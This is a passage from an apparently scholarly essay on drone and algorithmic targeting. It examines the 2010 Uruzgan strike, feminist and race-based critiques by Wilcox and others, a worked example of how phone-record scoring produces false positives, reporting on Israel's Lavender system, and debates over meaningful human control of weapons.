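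The Uruzgan record supports two of the three modes well. The crew interpreted blurred heat images as fighters, and they did so with feeling. The pilot said he hoped a river would drown the passengers, and someone remarked that a truck would make "a beautiful target". The algorithmic mode fits less well because people, not software, picked out these vehicles.

The record also strengthens the claim about race, for which the published targeting rules offer little evidence. The crew treated Muslim prayer as a sign of hostile intent and assumed the men were hiding weapons in their "man dresses", a slur for ordinary Afghan clothing. The crew could not tell the Taliban from people the Taliban had persecuted. Treating religion and dress as marks of a dangerous kind of person is close to what Wilcox means by racialization, even though neither is race.

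She calls the result a "necropolitics of massacre". Necropolitics is the political theorist Achille Mbembe's term for the power to decide who may live and who must die, which he traced through slavery and colonial rule. Jamie Allinson applied the idea to the same attack in "The necropolitics of drones" (2015). Gregory quotes Allinson's argument that under this logic everyone in the category "military-age male" must "pose a lethal threat to be met with equally lethal violence".

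Allinson's claim is too strong for Uruzgan. If the label had been enough, the crew would not have spent hours looking for rifles, and the controller would not have needed "enough to engage". Gregory dates the crew's switch from "guys" and "passengers" to "MAMs" (military-age males) to 05:34, about forty minutes after the controller had called the vehicles bad, so the label came after the suspicion. A weaker version of the claim holds. Once the crew had labeled the passengers military-age males, only women and children could raise a doubt about the target, and the crew resisted every report of a child.

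Allinson worked entirely from the crew transcript, as Gregory points out, and most other critics have relied on it too. Relying on the transcript makes the people in Nevada look more decisive than they were, because a commander on the ground ordered the strike and several command posts could have stopped it.

### The case for human error

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He wrote of a "desire to go kinetic", meaning to use lethal force. One of his investigators counted 13 places where the crew had changed the analysts' assessments to suit themselves. The crew's commanding officer replied that the air controller had been "leaning extremely far forward" before the drone arrived. Gregory thinks both criticisms have some merit, and the controller's message at 04:55 supports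 the officer's claim.

This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes, but other factors contributed. The ground commander thought fighters were about to surround his men, and poor communication kept him from learning otherwise. At the Special Forces command post in Kandahar, the more senior officers were asleep, and the captain on the night shift had been in the job for three weeks. A military lawyer who arrived shortly after eight saw nothing hostile in the video and said a few rifles would prove little in a country where everybody had a weapon. The officers in Kandahar agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know about this plan. He later said he had told Kandahar he was about to strike, but investigators could find no record of the message.

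Meanwhile, a colonel at Bagram, further up the chain of command, had walked into his command post and asked, "Have we dropped?" He pressed Kandahar for a strike. Afterwards he cited the vehicles' suspicious "pattern of life", a term that implies patient observation, and their approach to Khod. But he had misread the video feed. The vehicles had moved away from Khod, from about 5.5 kilometres to 15, and an icon on the video showed their direction.

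General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two and ordered new training. The investigation found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Holder finds this more worrying than the mistakes. The rules directed the crew to look for weapons, men of fighting age and movements that suggested an attack, and nobody had the job of asking who the passengers were. On this account, the crew worked through the requirements for a strike it already wanted, with an incentive under the rules to find them met, and did not knowingly disguise civilians as fighters. Holder concedes that one case cannot show how common this is.

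### What would tell the explanations apart

Confirmation bias explains why people cling to a belief, but the crew's assumptions about Afghans are needed to explain why prayer seemed to confirm this one. Those assumptions alone do not explain the attack, because intercepted messages and a nearby raid first made the Americans suspect the vehicles. So both explanations probably apply here.

It is hard to say how much weight each explanation deserves. The analysts in Florida saw the same pictures as the crew and reported children. The lawyer in Kandahar saw them too, and he saw no hostile intent. Their different jobs seem to have mattered more than a shared American way of seeing Afghan men, which should have led them to agree with the crew. The lawyer's account deserves somewhat less weight because he gave it after he knew that the dead were civilians, but the analysts sent their messages before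 the strike.

An experiment could better test why the crew misread what they saw, by showing trained crews the same footage and telling only half of them about the intercepted messages. If prayer and loose clothing look hostile only to crews told about the messages, pressure and expectation explain most of the misreading. If they look hostile to all the crews, Wilcox and Allinson have the stronger case. The military could run this test, but outsiders cannot, because it has not released the drone's video. The released file also has no interview with the camera operator.

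If the problem was error, better training and communication should fix it, so the results of reforms are also evidence. McHale recommended banning the term "military-age male" because it had "come to presume hostility", and McChrystal agreed. In 2013, the journalist Nick Turse found that the term and the thinking behind it were still in use. This slightly favours the critics, though the term's continued use doesn't show that it caused any deaths.

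### Seeing the victims and asking them

Adelman (2020), in *The Limits of Recognition*, doubts the common belief among opponents of drones that crews would hesitate to kill if they saw their targets as human beings. She cites the high rate of post-traumatic stress among operators as a sign that they know very well what they are doing. She also objects that the appeal to recognition leaves everything to one operator's conscience when scores of people take part in a strike. The stress is weaker evidence than she suggests, because an operator may grasp what happened only afterwards. But the Uruzgan attack supports her main point, because the crew watched people pray, ford a river and mend their cars, and even admired Afghans' skill as mechanics, without wanting the strike any less.

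The helicopter crew's response complicates Adelman's argument, because the sight of bright clothing did stop the shooting. The crew saw probable women and children, whom they took to be civilians, which is more specific than recognising the people below as human. Better sight can save people if it shows something that the watchers already accept as a reason not to fire, but it did not help the unarmed men in the same vehicles, who had no such sign.

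A second complaint is that scholars, like drone crews, focus on the screen. Jadaliyya's *Damage Control* objected that a symposium on drone cultures consisted almost entirely of white artists, scholars and practitioners, and argued for putting Afghans at the centre. Scholars' reliance on the Uruzgan crew transcript supports this complaint, since the passengers appear in it only through other people's descriptions.

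Edney-Browne (2020) partly addressed the complaint in *The Drone Interface*. In 2017 she interviewed 29 Afghans in Afghanistan and Greece who had lived under drones, and five American veterans of the drone programme. She concluded that the relation between the two groups is one of domination, which produces racism, sexism, poverty and alienation in both countries. Her chapters on Afghanistan cover injuries that disrupted work and schooling, the prospects of widows and orphans, and people's new fear of the mountains. In an earlier Truthout article, *I Saw Pieces of Bodies*, she described survivors living in perpetual fear. Most of these harms would not appear in a casualty count, and many would remain even if crews never mistook a civilian for a fighter.

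Only two of Edney-Browne's 29 interviewees were women, which she regrets in a project she calls feminist. Security concerns limited her stay in Kabul to two weeks. Her interviews can establish what kinds of harm people suffer, but not how common each kind is. Most of the interviewees were Pashtuns, whereas most of the Uruzgan passengers were Hazaras, who had set out fearing the Taliban and not the Americans. Nasim, a car mechanic who had been in one of the vehicles, asked, "Why would they attack us?"

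## Automated target identification and the human in the loop

Automated target identification is the use of software to flag people or objects as possible targets. In the Uruzgan attack, the people watching the video judged by eye who was a target. In April 2017, seven years later, the US Department of Defense proposed Project Maven, which was to apply machine learning to the mass of data its analysts could not get through. Wilcox thinks the old assumptions survive this change, though software might look like a remedy if the fault in Uruzgan lay with eager people who misread a video.

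### How a record becomes a flag

Suppose an army holds phone records for everyone in a district and wants a list of probable militants. Analysts begin with people they have already classified as militants or civilians, and these classifications are the training labels. The analysts also choose the features, which are the recorded facts the software will compare, such as who calls whom, how often someone changes handsets, where a phone is kept overnight, and perhaps a face in a photograph. The software calculates which features are more common among the labelled militants and gives each a weight. It then adds up each person's weights and flags everyone whose score passes a threshold that somebody has set. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the recommendation before anyone uses force.

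Human categories enter at each of these steps. If analysts label policemen as militants because the same movement pays both, the software will look for people who live like policemen. Sex can matter even when it carries little weight. Suppose the software flags anyone who scores at least 70 points, with 40 for regular calls to a known militant, 25 for frequent changes of phone, 20 for frequent moves and 15 for being male. A man who sells second-hand phones and rings his militant cousin every week scores 80, so the software flags him. His sister sells phones with him and rings the same cousin, but the software doesn't flag her because, without the points for being male, she scores 65.

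Deleting sex from the records might not help her brother much. In many places men and women have different jobs, contacts and travel patterns, so software trained on male militants can give weight to habits that are merely more common among men.

A separate problem is that real targets are rare. Suppose the district has a million adults, of whom 1,000 are militants, all men. If the software flags 90 per cent of the militants and only 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 900 militants and 9,990 other people.

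| Procedure | Militants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Stricter threshold (60% of militants, 0.1% of others) | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| Original threshold, then a person removes all women, who are half of the others flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| The same check, if women are only 5% of the others flagged | 900 | about 9,490 | 9% |

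More than nine in ten of the original flags are wrong, because the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 people who are not militants, which is 9,990 people. Raising the threshold makes the list more accurate but misses 400 militants instead of 100, and a commander who is short of targets has a reason to lower it again. Checking that each person is a man helps somewhat if the software has ignored sex, but removes hardly anyone if it has already learned to flag men.

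### Gender inside the algorithm

In the 2017 article, Wilcox uses gender to dispute the "supposed perfectibility of the algorithm", the hope that computation will rid security work of prejudice. She argues that algorithmic war puts gender "into the service of the violence it enables" rather than removing it. She also treats machine intelligence as a form of embodiment, rejecting the view that it is something other than human that takes decisions away from people. In the phone example, the score summarizes where bodies slept and whom they spoke to, and it is used to help decide which bodies a missile hits.

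In a lecture at Geneva's Graduate Institute in April 2018, Wilcox said that an operator who cannot tell whether a blurred figure is a man or a woman will tend to decide that it is a man, according to the Institute's *War beyond the Human* (2018). Hatred of the enemy population, camaraderie with the soldiers on the ground and the stress of the work all push operators toward that decision. This is plausible, and the Uruzgan crew did much the same, but it is evidence about operators, not automated identification. Wilcox can reply that her subject is the whole assemblage of people and machines, so it does not matter whether the assumption comes from the operator or the machine. But it does matter for the remedy, because retraining operators will not correct a bad label, nor will cleaning the data reduce the pressures on operators.

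Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017), in *Tracking and Targeting*, reach a similar conclusion from science and technology studies, which examines how technical systems and social life shape each other. They write that targeting rarely starts with the positive identification of an individual and much more often relies on profiling. They argue that tracking and targeting are "generative of their objects". They are more careful about this than many critics, since they also say that violence does not create its targets from nothing and that force may sometimes be a justified defence.

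The main example involves no algorithm. In July 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter over Baghdad mistook the cameras of two Reuters journalists for weapons and opened fire. Ethan McCord, a soldier on the ground, said that other men nearby did seem to be armed. But when a wounded cameraman tried to crawl away, the crew urged him to "pick up a weapon" so that they could shoot again. A blue van stopped to help him. The crew reported it as a black vehicle of a kind associated with insurgents and got permission to attack it. The van carried a father, who died, and his two small children. The brother of one of the journalists later told a film-maker that he was ready to kill the next American he met. This is a stronger sense of "generative" than relabelling a man on a screen, because the attack may have produced a real enemy.

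Jon Lindsay's article, which appeared in the journal issue that Suchman and her colleagues introduced, deals more directly with software. Lindsay served with an American special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. Analysts extracted data from the documents and prisoners taken in each raid and used it to choose the next target. Lindsay concluded that the system amplified the unit's existing preference for raids rather than clarifying the politics of Anbar province. This could happen without anyone being prejudiced against a particular man, because the unit collected the information that raids produce and so found reasons for more of them.

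### Who counts as the human

Wilcox's chapter "No Humans in the Loop: Killer Robots, Race and AI" appeared in the 2023 collection *Feminist AI*. In a review of the book, Johnson (2025) says the chapter is about "what we mean by human". Harrison, in another review, groups it with chapters that use the military history of technology to explore why people think of technology as masculine. The title reverses the usual demand that a human stay in the loop and raises the question of who counts as human.

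In 2017, as a research fellow at CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre, Wilcox wrote that theories of the "posthuman", which blur the line between people and machines, can reproduce ideas of "the human" that rely on race and gender. Her statement, on CRASSH's *Lauren Wilcox* page, cites critical race theorists and feminists who had made this criticism. Applied to targeting, the criticism implies that a human in the loop offers little protection to someone whom that human does not regard as an equal. Campaigners want a person to approve every killing because a person can recognise another's humanity, but the people who ran slavery and colonial wars were also human, and they denied full humanity to those they ruled.

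*Gender, Race and the Contested Politics of the Human in the 'Killer Robots'*, a paper for a June 2026 conference, covers related themes. The abstract describes the killer robot as an imaginary figure that stands in for a vast complex of people, data and targeting, and notes an "uncanny resemblance" between the robot and the enslaved person. The first point is useful because fear of robot soldiers can draw attention away from the human analysts. The resemblance to slavery is harder to turn into a claim about how any particular system selects targets.

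The argument about the human shows that human approval is not sufficient, but it does not show that approval is worthless. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw bright clothing, without needing a rule about who counts as human.

### The Lavender system in Gaza

Reports on Lavender appeared nine years after Wilcox's 2015 article, and also after the 2017 article and the 2023 chapter. Readers can use Lavender to test her ideas, but she did not have it as evidence.

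On 3 April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Earlier warnings about military AI had mostly concerned "Terminator-style autonomous weapons", as Fortune (2024) remarked. Lavender produced names rather than firing weapons. Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, put the number of names as high as 37,000.

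Abraham's sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that a sample check had found it about 90 per cent accurate in identifying links to Hamas. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Even people correctly linked to Hamas were not necessarily fighters, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government. One officer said that the training data had included employees of the interior security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Another said that the army lowered its threshold for attacks on days when it did not have enough targets.

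The passage most relevant to Wilcox describes the final check before officers authorised a bombing. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war they often spent about "20 seconds" on a target, just long enough to confirm that he was male. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be an error. The check would catch the error if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his brother. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

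If the officers' account is right, it strongly supports the claim that algorithms use gender, since officers used a person's sex to confirm the machine's choice. But being male was far from enough to make someone a target, because Gaza had more than half a million adult men and Lavender marked roughly one in fifteen of them. It selected them mostly from data about their phones and contacts.

The evidence on race is even weaker. Everyone Lavender scored lived in Gaza, and nearly all were Palestinian, so race cannot explain why it marked one man and not his neighbour. Race might explain why officers accepted such a brief check for this population. Testing that would require knowing what error rate the same army tolerates elsewhere, and the war with Hamas would still complicate the comparison.

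The phrase "body out of place" also doesn't fit the strikes very well. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could strike when they were at home at night with their families, where anyone would expect them to be.

The phrase "bodies out of place" better fits the features that such a system uses to identify targets. Abraham cited a guide to building one, written by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, which gives frequent changes of phone and address as examples of suspicious signs. The legal scholar Christiane Wilke, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Tracking and targeting*, has written that civilians under surveillance must keep proving that they are civilians by "not ever being out of place, out of time". War drove most of Gaza's people from their homes, and many changed phones and addresses as a result, so a family that has fled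 three times cannot prove its civilian status in this way.

The Israeli military denied the central allegation. In a statement the Guardian published with its own version of the story, the military said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. A database that combines sources can also rank people, so the two descriptions of the software are fairly similar. The accounts conflict over what officers did with its results. The allegation comes from six sources rather than one, which strengthens it, but none of them gave a name. The military's statement describes what its procedures require, so it could be accurate even if officers skipped them.

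In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025, when the Gaza health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead. Named fighters were about 17 per cent of that total. The military called the figures incorrect. The database would miss fighters whom nobody had listed or identified, and it does not show which strikes began with Lavender, so the system's error rate cannot be calculated from it. The percentage is hard to reconcile with precise targeting overall, but a correctly chosen target bombed at home among relatives would lower it just as a wrongly chosen one would. One intelligence source told the reporters that the army promoted people to the rank of terrorist after they died, a practice similar to the American counting rule of 2012.

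### The case for trusting the machine

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks that critics of autonomous weapons have a mistaken idea of the human. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he observes that almost every critique rests on the complaint that such weapons are not human. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, when announcing a talk by Heller in January 2026, described the legal version as the claim that killer robots will never comply with the law of war as well as human soldiers. But human soldiers get tired, angry and frightened, and they see what they expect to see. Software could apply the rules of distinction, which separate combatants from civilians, in the same way at any hour.

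Some writers go further and question whether anyone needs to approve each attack. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if a weapon works better without a human in the loop, safety is a poor reason to keep one there. The philosopher Nathan Wood defends using some systems that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time.

Neither Heller nor Wilcox believes in the wise, humane soldier whom the campaign against killer robots wants to keep in charge, and the Baghdad and Uruzgan recordings support them both on this point. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic oppose Heller's conclusions but credit him with treating people in war as "cognitively and morally flawed". Heller and Wilcox disagree about whether software escapes those flaws.

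Auditors can test targeting software for bias in a way that they can't test a drone crew. They can change "male" to "female" in 10,000 records, run the scores again and count how many flags disappear. If armies ran such tests and published the results, they could find and reduce some of the bias that Wilcox describes.

But consistency is only as good as the rule the software applies, and in targeting it is unusually hard to learn whether the rule was right. A bank that refuses loans by algorithm at least finds out which of its borrowers repay, but an army that kills a stranger seldom investigates who he was. If the army counts him as a fighter by default and analysts train the software on that label, it will get better at finding people like him and score well on its own tests. Whether software distinguishes fighters from civilians better than soldiers do therefore depends partly on who investigates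 the dead. Heller may be right about a well-tested system with reliable labels, but the published accounts of Lavender do not describe one.

### Whether human control is enough

A defender of Lavender's design could argue that the fault lay in a careless check, and that a proper one would have been a sufficient safeguard. This is reasonable, and much of the feminist literature partly agrees. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy's briefing *Militarising Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which discusses Gaza, distinguishes keeping a human in the loop from meaningful human control. For control to be meaningful, the person approving a strike needs time, information that does not come from the machine alone, and the power to refuse without penalty. An officer who had 20 seconds to check the target's sex had very little of this.

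Armies are unlikely to review every name properly. If each review takes two hours, reviewing 37,000 names takes 74,000 hours, and the army loses the speed it bought the software for. Intimacies of Remote Warfare summarises a related argument by Renic and Schwarz (2023) that as targeting becomes a computerised routine, the people carrying it out lose their sense of responsibility, and those they target become objects. This happens even to conscientious staff, so adding a signature at the end may not undo it.

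In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Machiko Kanetake draws on liberal, critical race and postmodern feminism to ask which humans take part in control and which are missing. Having more women among the officers and engineers, as a liberal feminist might want, would have done little for a man whom the officers checked only for being male. The critical race question of whose lives and knowledge the designers take into account addresses more of the problem. People from Gaza could have told the programmers why a law-abiding family might own five phones. An army is unlikely to let the population it is watching review its software, but it could let independent investigators do so afterwards.

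Emily Jones, a feminist scholar of international law, objects to separating humans from machines in this debate. According to a Völkerrechtsblog review of her book, she points out that the two "are already working together to make life/death decisions", and that these collaborations escape notice because diplomats are looking for a weapon that acts alone. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom takes the most radical position, and in a submission to the United Nations it calls prohibition of the military use of AI "the only responsible path". Such a ban would rule out a targeting list like Lavender's, but also software that might warn a crew that there are children in a vehicle.

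States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and through a formal expert group since 2017. They broadly agree that people should keep some meaningful or appropriate control, but disagree on what this requires. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York. The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Under a mandate agreed in 2023, the group was to draft elements of a possible agreement, preferably before the end of 2025, and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A treaty limited to those weapons would not cover Lavender, because an officer approved each name.
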